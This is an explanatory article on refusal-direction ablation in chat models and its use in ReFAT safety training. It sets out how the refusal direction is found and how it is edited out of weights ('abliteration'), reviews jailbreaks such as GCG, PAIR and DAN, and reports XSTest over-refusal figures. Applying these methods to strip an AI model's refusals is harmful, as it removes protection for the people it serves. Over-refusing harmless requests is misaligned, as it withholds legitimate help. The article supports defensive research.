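# Refusal-feature ablation as a simulated attack during safety training

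## How language models refuse and how refusal can be removed

Refusal-feature ablation erases a signal in a language model's internal activations that the model relies on to refuse harmful requests. Without this signal, the model will often comply. Ablation began as a research tool, but it also works as an attack on models whose weights are public. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) erased the signal during safety training and trained the model to refuse anyway, so that refusal would depend less on one easily removed quantity. Other groups have since built variants of this method. All of these methods use some basic linear algebra and build on a 2024 finding about how chat models represent the decision to refuse.

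### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, which is a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. A layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a small neural network (the MLP), which works on each position separately. Each part computes an update and adds it to the vector.

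The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets the layers pass information to one another. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

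Layers only add to the residual stream, so whatever a layer writes along some direction stays there until a later layer cancels it. This also means that someone who can edit the stream can delete one piece of information and leave the rest alone, provided the model stores that piece along a direction of its own. The stream's vector at a given layer and position is called an activation. Chat models wrap each user message in a template, which puts a few fixed tokens between the end of the request and the start of the answer. At those tokens the model has processed the whole request but has not begun to reply, so they are a natural place to look for the decision to refuse.

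### Refusal training and jailbreaks

A model trained only to predict text does not reliably refuse harmful requests, so developers train it to refuse afterwards. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, further training on example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a polite refusal. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), refusals in about 5 percent of the training pairs are often enough for the model to respond safely to about 95 percent of toxic prompts. Developers also use preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour the better of two answers. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem found in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) that the choice of method affects how the model computes refusal internally.

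Refusal learned in this way can depend on wording. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, gave OpenAI's o3 model two requests for the same technical details about igniting pyrotechnics. The model fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the blunter one. In response, starting with GPT-5, OpenAI rewarded answers for being as helpful as a safety policy allows, with outright refusal as one option among several. Refusal-ablation training still aims for a plain refusal whenever the request is harmful.

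A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to do what it would refuse if asked directly. People write some jailbreaks by hand and share them as templates. Programs find others, and three of these programs appear repeatedly in the results: GCG, which optimises a string of tokens attached to the request; PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request; and AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm. An attacker who has the model's weights can also leave the prompt alone and change the activations.

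### One direction that controls refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the activations at the template tokens after the instruction, and averaged each group. Then they subtracted one average from the other:

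d = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

This estimate is called the difference in means. The vector d runs from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one. Dividing d by its length gives the refusal direction r, which has length 1. Each combination of layer and template position yields a candidate direction. For each model, Arditi and colleagues kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on separate validation prompts without much changing the model's behaviour on harmless ones.

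A gap between the two averages is weak evidence on its own, because harmful and harmless requests differ in vocabulary and topic, and any of those differences could show up in d. Arditi and colleagues therefore intervened on the direction in two ways.

In the addition test, they added d to the residual stream while the models processed 100 harmless instructions, and the models refused instructions they normally answered. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide the information because yoga can be "dangerous and potentially harmful". In the removal test, they deleted the component along r at every layer and token position while the models processed 100 harmful requests. The models normally refused nearly all of these requests, but with the component deleted they refused fewer and produced unsafe answers. Adding the direction is therefore enough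 to cause refusal, and removing it is enough to prevent many refusals.

The removal can also be made permanent. Everything in the residual stream comes from matrices of learned weights, so editing each matrix to remove the component along r from its output prevents the model from writing along that direction. Arditi and colleagues prove that this edit is equivalent to deleting the component while the model runs. Practitioners now call the edit abliteration. It needs no further training or examples of harmful answers, and for a 70-billion-parameter model it cost less than five dollars of computing.

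They tested the edited models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. The figures are percentages of requests the model fulfilled, according to the benchmark's classifier. The system prompt is a standing instruction that precedes the conversation.

| Model | Unedited, direct request | Edited, default system prompt | Edited, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
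| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

With their default system prompt, which explicitly asks for safe answers, the edited Llama 2 models still withheld most of what the requests asked for. The prompt's wording alone does not explain this, since the same prompt lowered the rate for the edited Qwen 7B only from 79.2 to 75.5 percent. Arditi and colleagues suggest that the model families respond differently to system-level instructions, but they leave the question open. Llama 2, at least, may therefore be able to give a safe answer without relying on r.

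The edit did little damage to general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects, Llama 3 70B scored 79.9 before the edit and 79.8 after it, and the largest loss among the 13 models was 2.0 points, for Qwen 7B. But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common falsehoods, fell for every model, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Its questions touch on conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects these models tend to refuse.

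Arditi and colleagues present their work as an existence proof and do not claim to have found the best way to extract the direction. The name "refusal direction" describes what happens when someone adds or removes the vector, but the vector could represent something closer to harm or danger. Later work, including *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), disputes that a single direction fully explains refusal.

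### Projection and the affine form

The refusal feature of an activation h is how far h extends along r, which is the dot product r·h. (Yu and colleagues also use the name for the direction itself.) Refusal ablation removes or resets this number. Arditi and colleagues did it by projection:

h' = h − r(r·h)

The formula measures the refusal feature and subtracts exactly that much of r, so that the new activation has a refusal feature of zero. Everything at right angles to r stays as it was. The affine form adds a term that puts the feature back to its average value on harmless prompts:

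h' = h − r(r·h) + r(r·μ_harmless)

A two-dimensional example shows the difference between projection and the affine form. If the harmful prompts average (6, 1) and the harmless ones average (2, 1), the difference in means is (4, 0), so r = (1, 0) and the refusal feature is the first coordinate. A harmful prompt at (7, 3) therefore has a refusal feature of 7. Projection subtracts 7 from the first coordinate, which gives (0, 3). The affine form then adds the harmless average of 2, which gives (2, 3). Both leave the second coordinate, which might carry the topic or language of the request, at 3.

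The affine form leaves the average harmless prompt at (2, 1), but projection moves it to (0, 1), although there was nothing harmful about it to remove. If harmless prompts in this model range from 1 to 3 along r and harmful ones from 5 to 7, a value of 0 lies outside both ranges, and the later layers have never processed such an activation. They may treat it as very harmless, or they may produce incoherent output.

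Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, made the general argument that setting a feature to zero relies on the origin meaning "absent", while typical activations can lie far from it. Their clearest case is a chat model built on RWKV v5, a recurrent network rather than a transformer. Plain projection made the model output strings of meaningless characters, but with the harmless average restored, it wrote coherent text and did not refuse.

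For transformers the evidence is less one-sided. Yu and colleagues saw significant degradation in small early experiments when they zeroed the direction, and they show that harmless prompts in Llama 3 8B do not centre near zero along it. In Gemma 2B the harmless prompts sit much closer to zero, which they offer as a possible reason why Arditi and colleagues reported no such damage. But Llama 3 8B was also among the models that Arditi and colleagues edited by plain projection, and it lost only 0.8 points on MMLU. One difference between the set-ups may account for this. Arditi and colleagues removed a single vector throughout the network, chosen partly because its removal left behaviour on harmless prompts nearly unchanged, whereas Yu and colleagues compute a separate direction for each layer and do not screen them. The affine form is the safer default, though projection does not always do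 harm. (ReFAT's training step uses a simpler subtraction of its own.)

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The idea of practising against an attack is older than chat models. Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs so that it still behaves correctly under attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form for image classifiers, which a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice can fool:

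min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_(δ∈S) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, y is the correct output, and θ is the model's weights. L is the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, and E is the average over the training data. In the inner maximization, the attacker finds the allowed change δ that raises the loss most for this model on this input. In the outer minimization, the trainer adjusts the weights to keep the average loss low under those worst changes. For refusal, x is a harmful request, y is a refusal, and the attacker looks for the change that makes a refusal least likely compared with a compliant answer.

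A model that solves this problem well is robust to every attack in S, but it may not be robust to attacks outside S. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), adversarial training similarly makes language models more robust to the types of attack used in training, and it can lower their performance on ordinary inputs.

Finding the inner maximum takes most of the computation. The worst change depends on the current weights, which every training step alters, so the trainer has to keep searching for new attacks. With images, the search is at least smooth. Mądry and colleagues take a number of small steps along the gradient, which shows how each pixel should change to raise the loss. Each of these steps requires a forward pass through the network to compute the output and a backward pass to compute the gradient.

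An attacker can't change text gradually, because there is nothing halfway between one token and another. Appending 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 gives 10^100 possible strings. Good heuristics avoid trying them all, but a single attack can still take thousands of model evaluations, as Yu and colleagues note. One remedy is to attack the vectors inside the model instead of the text, which makes gradients usable. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives this as the reason such continuous attacks are efficient, and *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) describes them as orders of magnitude more efficient than text search. Training methods that use continuous attacks, including CAT and LAT, the two in ReFAT's evaluation, must still run a gradient search for each batch of training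 examples.

Refusal ablation removes the need to search for an attack. The trainer averages two groups of activations, subtracts one average from the other, and simulates an attack by removing the resulting refusal feature. This is a good substitute for searching only if removing the feature comes close to the worst that a real attacker could do, or at least resembles it, which has to be tested experimentally.

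### How researchers score a defence

The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a judge says the model fulfilled under an attack. Lower is better for a defence. HarmBench, which Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *HarmBench*, contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them in text only. For N attacked prompts aimed at a given behaviour, the rate is

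ASR = (1/N) Σ c(answer_i, behaviour)

where c is a classifier that returns 1 if the answer exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The simplicity is deceptive. Mazeika and colleagues found that the length of the answers alone could shift the rate by up to 30 percent under the older scoring methods, and they fixed it at 512 tokens. Papers also differ in what they count as one success. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes an average over attempts from versions in which a request counts as broken if any of several attempts, or any of several attacks, gets through. If each attempt succeeds one time in ten, independently of the others, the average is 10 percent, and the rate for "any of ten attempts" is about 65 percent.

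Early studies judged answers by searching for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted their absence as a success. Arditi and colleagues show that this method can count harmless answers as successes. When asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, an edited Llama 3 model explained that the Earth is round, an answer with no refusal phrase and no harmful content. They therefore paired phrase matching with a safety classifier, Llama Guard 2. Most recent papers use a language model as the judge, either one fine-tuned for the task, like HarmBench's, or a general model with written instructions.

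These judges are fairly accurate but far from perfect. Mu's *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six of them with human labels on 400 responses. HarmBench's classifier agreed with the humans 88.3 percent of the time, StrongReject, which grades how specific and convincing an answer is, 89.5 percent, and JADES, the best of the six, 92.3 percent. An error rate near one in nine is tolerable when a defence cuts the attack success rate from 60 percent to 10, but it makes a gap of two or three points between defences hard to interpret. The choice of judge can also reverse a ranking. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites one jailbreak that, under a rule-based judge, succeeded on 24 percent of requests to Claude Haiku and 40 percent of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the figures were 64 and 36 percent. Comparisons within one paper,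 with the same judge and requests throughout, are therefore more reliable than comparisons between papers.

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so the rate means little without a check for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. The usual test is *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as questions about killing weeds in a garden, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Llama 2 70B with its original system prompt fully refused 38 percent of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6 percent. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4 percent and partly refused 2 percent. Some later papers report the share of safe prompts refused and others the share answered, so a high XSTest number can be bad or good depending on the paper.

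Capability tests detect a different kind of damage, where the model still answers but its answers are worse. MMLU is the most common test. Many papers add MT-Bench, in which a judge model grades open-ended conversation, or GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MMLU can miss this damage because a model can keep its score on multiple-choice questions while its longer answers become evasive or repetitive.

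## Do jailbreak prompts suppress the refusal direction?

Yu and colleagues argue that jailbreaks share one mechanism, lowering the refusal feature of a harmful request until the model processes the request as harmless. This would apply both to GCG, whose strings often read like gibberish, and to PAIR, whose rewrites are fluent prose. Arditi and colleagues had already observed that optimised suffixes suppress the refusal direction.

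Yu and colleagues studied the chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They estimated a refusal direction at every layer from the activations at the last token of the user's turn, using 500 harmful requests from AdvBench and 500 everyday instructions from Alpaca, both public datasets. They then attacked the models on 400 HarmBench requests using GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and HumanJailbreaks, a fixed set of handwritten templates that people had shared online.

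### The shift that an attack causes

For each attack, Yu and colleagues kept the prompts that got through and compared their average activation with that of the original requests:

s = μ_attacked − μ_original

If attacks act like refusal ablation, s should point from harmful towards harmless, along −r. Yu and colleagues measured how closely s aligns with −r using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. As a baseline, they replaced r with the difference between the averages of two random groups drawn from the pooled harmful and harmless prompts. The average similarity was significantly above this baseline for all four attacks and all three models. The alignment appeared in every layer except the earliest.

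Even a small cosine similarity can be above chance here. Llama 3 8B has 4,096 numbers in each activation, and two random vectors of that size typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.016 in either direction. The square of the cosine is more informative, because it gives the share of the shift's squared length that lies along r. Yu and colleagues plot their similarities on axes whose highest marks are 0.5 for Llama 3 and Mistral and 0.8 for Gemma, so the values cannot be far above those. A cosine of 0.5 means that a quarter of the squared length lies along r, so in Llama 3 and Mistral most of the shift lies in directions that ablation does not change. Some of the rest must come from harmless side effects of the attack, such as a longer prompt or a different style, but some of it could also weaken refusal.

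Yu and colleagues also plot the prompts in two dimensions, where the attacked requests move from the harmful cluster towards the harmless one. But they chose the axes to capture the variation among ordinary harmful and harmless prompts, so the plot mostly shows movement between those groups and leaves out movement in other directions.

They also averaged only over successful attacks. If failed attacks cause the same shift, the shift does not explain success. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, compared successful and failed attacks for four handwritten roleplay framings. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and measured the average difference between the two activations. Then they added the roleplay and calculated how much of that difference remained along its original direction. In the late layers of three models,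 at the tokens that introduce the answer, 9 to 14 percent remained for requests the models no longer refused, and 26 to 30 percent remained for requests they still refused.

A weaker signal thus went together with a successful jailbreak, as Yu and colleagues would predict. But the failed jailbreaks had also erased at least 70 percent of the signal, and the models refused anyway. Either a small remainder is enough for refusal or the models were relying on something else as well. The loss also depended on position. At the tokens of the request itself, 75 to 80 percent of the difference survived a successful roleplay. (For the Llama and Qwen models, adding the roleplay also meant dropping a short system prompt, which could account for part of the change. Gemma 2 9B had no system prompt in either condition and showed the same pattern.)

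Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took a simpler measurement in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, which introduced the DeepRefusal training method. They found that the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the refusal direction dropped markedly on jailbreak prompts, and inferred from this that ablating the direction simulates the worst case of a jailbreak.

Their measurement agrees with the account of Yu and colleagues but adds little support for it, because cosine similarity with r also depends on the activation's other components. For example, if r is the first axis, a two-dimensional activation of (7, 3) has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with r. If a jailbreak changes the activation to (7, 10), the similarity falls to 0.57, although the refusal feature is still 7. Even a real fall in the feature would not show that removing it is the worst an attack can do.

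### Restoring the refusal feature

To test for a causal link, Yu and colleagues gave the models the successful jailbreak prompts again and reset the refusal feature while the models ran:

h' = h − r(r·h) + r(r·μ_original)

To restore the feature, Yu and colleagues used the affine form again, but with the average of the original harmful requests in place of the harmless average. Restoring the feature sharply reduced the success rates of all four attacks on all three models. They conclude that the attacks depend on suppressing the feature.

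This is much better evidence than the cosine similarities. If an attack had left the feature at its usual level for harmful requests, the reset would have changed little. So the attacks must have lowered the feature, and undoing that was enough to restore refusal.

Resetting the refusal feature could force a refusal whatever the reason for its low value, so a refusal after the reset does not show that the attacks work only by lowering the feature. Arditi and colleagues made models refuse a question about yoga by adding the difference in means, d. The reset does almost the same thing to an average harmless prompt, since it raises the feature from its average on harmless prompts to its average on harmful ones, and the gap between those averages is the length of d. Suppose that PAIR disguises a request so well that the model no longer recognises it as harmful. The refusal feature will then be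 low, as it is for a cake recipe, and resetting it will make the model refuse, as it might refuse the recipe. But the attack will have succeeded by preventing the model from recognising harm at an earlier stage of the computation.

An attack can also weaken several signals at once. For example, a model might refuse whenever the sum of its refusal feature and a second signal exceeds 7.5. On a plain harmful request, the two values are 6 and 4. An attack lowers them to 4 and 3, so the sum is 7 and the model complies. Restoring only the refusal feature raises the sum to 9, and restoring only the second signal raises it to 8. Either repair brings back refusal, so the success of one doesn't rule out the other signal as a cause.

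Yu and colleagues did check whether the intervention had simply broken the models. They report these scores on MMLU and MT-Bench:

| Model | MMLU, normal | MMLU, with intervention | MT-Bench, normal | MT-Bench, with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 65.9 | 65.5 | 7.24 | 7.07 |
| Mistral 7B | 58.9 | 58.1 | 7.02 | 6.97 |
| Gemma 7B | 52.0 | 51.8 | 6.60 | 6.74 |

These small changes make it unlikely that the attacks failed because the models had started to produce nonsense. They are also surprising, because MT-Bench consists of ordinary harmless conversation, and the scores should have collapsed if restoring the feature makes models refuse harmless requests. However, it is unclear whether Yu and colleagues ablated or restored the feature in this check. They write that the models underwent refusal ablation, but they refer to the formula for restoration, which pushes the feature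 the opposite way. If they ablated the feature, the scores don't show the effect of restoration. If they restored it, the models kept answering harmless requests, and the objection from the yoga example is much weaker. They don't report how often the models refused harmless requests with the feature restored, which would resolve the question.

Chowdhury and colleagues did measure this side effect for a related repair. In an exploratory test, they added back the part of the harmful-harmless difference that roleplay had removed. With selected settings, the models refused every request that had previously got through, but the test used the same requests to compute the repair and to evaluate it. In a later experiment with separate requests, they shifted the activations towards their average on prompts without the fictional scenario. Harmful compliance fell, but refusals of matched harmless requests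 rose by 33.5 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and by 87.4 points in Gemma 2 9B, which a test on harmful prompts alone would have missed.

Other interventions can restore refusal too. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) copied small components of a plain request's activations into those of the corresponding jailbreak until the model's first output token matched that of its original refusal. In early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, this took six to eight changes on average. For one jailbreak that told the model it was in a "Developer Mode", two changes in a middle layer were enough: strengthening a component that responds to harmful requests and weakening one that responds to harmless questions about code. Kumar and Ahuja therefore think the causes of a jailbreak's success have to be worked out prompt by prompt. Their measure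 is rough, since a model can begin with a refusal and then comply, but the Developer Mode result does show that a jailbreak can both suppress a sign of harm and add a sign of harmlessness.

### Is ablation close to the worst case?

Adversarial training also needs an attack that is strong for the model being trained. To test whether refusal-feature ablation is strong in this sense, Yu and colleagues compared the refusal direction with random ones. They took the HarmBench requests that each model refused when asked directly and scored how strongly the model preferred a refusal to a compliant answer. For each request, they tried 100 vectors of length 1, of which 99 were random and one was the refusal direction from a single layer. They added each vector in turn to the residual stream at all layers and ranked the vectors by how much they lowered the preference for refusing. A rank of 100 means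 that the refusal direction lowered it more than every random vector did. Refusal directions from the last few layers ranked so high that Yu and colleagues describe ablation as approximating the worst-case perturbation.

This test is weak because random vectors usually have little effect on the score. For a small added vector δ, the score changes by approximately g·δ, where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the added vector. The worst vector of length 1 points opposite to g and lowers the score by |g|. A random vector of the same length in n dimensions typically changes the score by about |g|/√n. With n = 4,096, that is |g|/64, or 1.6 percent of the worst case. The strongest of 99 random vectors will usually reach about two and a half times the typical value, or 4 percent of the worst case. A direction would therefore usually rank first whether it had 5 percent or 95 percent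 of the worst possible effect.

The fair comparison is with a vector of the same length found by following the gradient, the kind of search CAT and LAT use during training. Yu and colleagues do not report this comparison. There is some reason to expect the gradient-based vector to be more effective, because Kumar and Ahuja describe work by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) in which gradient optimisation found a set of directions that controlled refusal better.

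The printed formulas add a complication. Yu and colleagues define the preference for refusing as

z = log p(refusal) / log p(compliance)

Both logarithms are negative, so z falls when refusal becomes more likely, but the paper treats a high z as safe. The ranking formula also adds the refusal direction, which promotes refusal, whereas ablation removes it. If the code follows the formulas, these two reversals together give the highest rank to the vector that most promotes refusal. The conclusion would probably still hold, because subtracting a small vector has roughly the opposite effect of adding it.

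Ablation, however, removes the whole refusal feature, which may be far larger than a step of length 1. Its success rate as an attack is a more direct measure of its strength. On the original models, ablation had a success rate of 53.3 percent for Llama 3, 85.6 percent for Mistral and 92.8 percent for Gemma. The best of the four prompt attacks reached 29.9, 77.4 and 61.4 percent respectively. Ablation is therefore a harsher test than any of these attacks, which makes it useful in training. But a model that withstands it may still fail against a weaker attack that changes something other than the refusal feature.

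### Jailbreaks that leave the direction active

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, looked for such attacks by measuring two directions in Llama 3.1 8B. They took a harmfulness direction from the last token of the request and a refusal direction from a template token after it, since *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* had found that models represent the two separately. They then located successful prompts from three kinds of jailbreak along both directions, before the model had produced any output:

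| Jailbreak | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| DAN, which assigns the model a persona | active | suppressed |
| PAIR, which rewrites the request | suppressed | active |
| CodeAttack, which hides the request in code | suppressed | suppressed |

DAN and CodeAttack fit Yu and colleagues' account that jailbreaks work by suppressing the refusal direction, but PAIR does not. If a jailbreak can succeed while that direction is active, training with the direction removed simulates a different failure from the one the jailbreak causes.

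However, Yu and colleagues found that PAIR moves activations against the refusal direction and that restoring the feature stops the attack. The two papers may be using "refusal direction" for different things. Yu and colleagues took their direction from the last token of the user's turn. If that token is the end of the request, their direction is closer to what Chua and colleagues call harmfulness, and both papers found that PAIR suppresses it. In that case, ablating the direction as Yu and colleagues do would cover PAIR, but DAN would be harder to cover because it leaves harmfulness active.

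Earlier evidence on harmfulness is mixed as well. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) reports that most of the effective jailbreak types substantially reduce how harmful a prompt appears to the model, but that the size of the reduction does not clearly track their success rate. One possible explanation in that paper is that the model's tendency to follow instructions can outweigh perceived harmfulness even when the latter stays fairly high. Kumar and Ahuja cite a still earlier study by Zou and colleagues, in which the model correctly represented the request as harmful in 90 percent of successful jailbreaks.

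Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, studied the question at a finer scale. They used transcoders, auxiliary networks that break a layer's computation into many narrow features, to find features that refusal depends on. They then compared refused requests with successful PAIR rewrites. In Qwen3 8B, six of the ten features they examined became less active under the rewrite, two of them by more than half, and four became more active. They also showed that suppression can cause compliance by itself. Without changing the prompt, they amplified eightfold the features that inhibit a safety feature. The safety feature's activity fell by 42 percent on average, and the models answered 29 percent of the requests they had been refusing. When they amplified random features from the same layers instead, the models answered only 5 percent.

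This supports Yu and colleagues, but two other results complicate their claim. In Gemma 3 4B, switching off one feature turned 82.5 percent of the tested refusals into compliance, yet PAIR made that feature 16 percent more active. So a feature can be necessary for refusal without being what an attack suppresses. Restoring a single suppressed feature also rarely brought refusal back. Swain and Dutta take this as a sign that refusal is spread over several features. The refusal direction may work when single features don't because it averages over many of them.

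How well the direction captures refusal also depends on the prompts used. Swain and Dutta tested whether the difference-in-means direction separates refused harmful prompts from benign ones in WildJailbreak, a large, varied collection of prompts. They measured the probability that a refused prompt lies further along the direction than a benign one, where random guessing would score 0.5. The direction scored 0.546 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.453 in Qwen3 8B. These models were evidently refusing many requests that the direction did not separate from benign ones.

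Yu and colleagues found a similar limit in their own method. Some GCG prompts still broke the Llama 3 model they had trained under ablation, and these often made it answer in another language, such as Italian, or in colloquial English. They attribute the failures to their use of Alpaca instructions, whose language is very different, as the harmless examples for computing the refusal direction. They recommend using more varied prompts.

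## ReFAT: training a model to refuse with its refusal feature removed

Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) adds a simulated attack to supervised fine-tuning. In about half of the training steps, the trainer shifts the model's activations on harmful requests towards those on harmless ones and still trains it to refuse. Yu and colleagues presented the method at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They tested it on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, the three chat models in which they had studied jailbreaks.

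### The losses and the training step

ReFAT needs harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. Each kind of pair has its own loss, and training minimises the sum:

L = L_refusal + L_utility

L_refusal = −E[ z · log p(y | x, H − D) + (1 − z) · log p(y | x, H) ]

L_utility = −E[ log p(y | x, H) ]

Here x is the request, y is the desired answer, and p is the probability that the model gives that answer. H stands for the model's activations on the request, D for the layers' difference-in-means vectors d, and E for the average over the training data. z is 1 or 0 with equal probability. When z is 1, the trainer subtracts d from the activations and the model still has to produce the refusal, and when z is 0, the activations stay as they are.

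The negative logarithm is close to zero when the model is nearly certain to give the desired answer, and it grows as that answer becomes less likely. Suppose a model starts its refusal with probability 0.95 normally and 0.05 with d removed. The losses are about 0.05 and 3.0, so nearly all of the training signal comes from the steps with d removed. The utility loss stops the model from learning to refuse everything.

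One training step runs as follows:

1. The trainer takes a batch of harmful and harmless requests with their desired answers.
2. At every fourth step, the trainer also runs 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests from the training data through the current model and recomputes d for each layer.
3. With probability 0.5, the trainer subtracts each layer's d from the activations of the harmful requests, starting about a quarter of the way up the network. The harmless requests always go through unchanged.
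4. The trainer computes both losses and updates the weights.

ReFAT recomputes d because every update changes the activations, so a direction from the start of training would gradually go out of date. But an average over 32 prompts has about four times the random error of an average over 500, the number Yu and colleagues used when they analysed jailbreaks. Recomputing may also be unnecessary, since Xie and colleagues later got better results with one fixed direction.

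Yu and colleagues chose the ablation probability and the layers by experiment. Of the four probabilities they tried, 0.5 gave the best balance between safety on plain requests and safety on attacked ones. At a probability of 1, the model would never be trained to refuse with its refusal feature intact, which is its normal state when someone makes a harmful request without an attack. They subtracted d in layers 8 to 32 of Llama 3 and Mistral and in layers 7 to 28 of Gemma. Training was often most stable when they ablated only the last 50 or 75 percent of the layers.

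Training uses LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and gives each weight matrix a small trainable correction, the product of two thin matrices. The width of the thin matrices, called the rank, is 128 for Llama 3 and Mistral and 64 for Gemma. At rank 128, the two thin matrices for a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix contain about 1 million numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the weight matrix itself. Training lasts one epoch, a single pass through the data, or at most about 320 steps for Llama 3. More epochs raised the average attack success rate, which Yu and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

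ReFAT removes the refusal feature only during training. The deployed model is an ordinary network with changed weights, and its refusal feature is present. Steering methods instead edit the activations each time the model answers. ReFAT also needs no examples of harmful answers. CAT and R2D2, two of the methods in its evaluation, need them because they train the model away from a harmful answer as well as towards a safe one.

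### Subtraction instead of projection

Arditi and colleagues deleted whatever each activation had along r, so they removed a different amount from each prompt. The ReFAT formula removes the same vector from every harmful prompt:

h' = h − d

In the two-dimensional example, the harmful prompts average (6, 1), the harmless ones average (2, 1), and d is (4, 0). The harmful prompt at (7, 3) therefore moves to (3, 3). The average harmful prompt moves to (2, 1), exactly onto the harmless average. This is true for any two groups, because

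μ_harmful − d = μ_harmful − (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) = μ_harmless

The three operations treat individual prompts differently:

| Harmful prompt | Projection | Affine form | Subtraction of d |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (6, 1), the average | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| (7, 3) | (0, 3) | (2, 3) | (3, 3) |

Projection and the affine form give every prompt the same value of the refusal feature. Subtraction keeps the differences between prompts, so harmful prompts that ranged from 5 to 7 along r now range from 1 to 3, like the harmless ones. The most blatant harmful request still has the highest value in its group, but a harmless request could also have a value of 3.

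Yu and colleagues say they left the harmless average of the affine form out of the training step because computing it slowed training and brought little improvement in preliminary experiments. Their formula and pseudocode both subtract the full difference vector, rather than using the plain projection that had damaged Llama 3 in their early tests. Subtracting this vector moves the typical harmful prompt to where harmless prompts lie on average, so the separate harmless-average term is not needed for that purpose.

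Subtracting d at many layers can overshoot. The residual stream carries each change forward, so a prompt that has lost d at layer 8 arrives at layer 9 without it. A second projection along the same direction would have nothing left to remove, but a second subtraction removes another whole vector. If layers 8 and 9 both have d = (4, 0) and layer 9 itself adds nothing along the first axis, the average harmful prompt goes from (6, 1) to (2, 1) and then to (−2, 1), far outside the harmless range. Over the 25 layers in Llama 3, the overshoot could become large. The trainer could avoid it by subtracting only the part of d that is new at each layer, but the published formula and pseudocode don't include this correction.

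Anyone repeating the experiment has to decide such details themselves. Coalson and Hong (2026) left ReFAT out of their comparison of defences in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* because ReFAT had no official implementation and they could not reliably reproduce its reported results.

### What the model can still use

A model that still refuses harmful requests with d removed must distinguish them from harmless ones in some other way. The vector d is the difference between the two groups' averages, so after one exact subtraction the averages are the same in every direction in that layer, including those at right angles to r. Any remaining evidence of harmfulness has to come from individual prompts, other layers or other token positions.

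Other directions can carry evidence of harmfulness that cancels out in the average. Suppose half of the harmful prompts have a second coordinate of 3 and the other half have −1, while all the harmless prompts are close to 1. Both groups average about 1, but every harmful prompt is about 2 away from the harmless ones. The coordinate might represent topic, with weapons at one end, fraud at the other and everyday subjects in between. The MLPs in the later layers are non-linear, so they can learn to respond to both ends. The model would then refuse based on several narrower signals instead of one general one.

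The model can also use its early layers. In Llama 3 the first seven layers work normally, so the model can recognise a harmful request there and pass the result on in a form that the difference in means does not pick up. If training only moved the general signal to a new direction, the trainer would find that direction within four steps and subtract it too.

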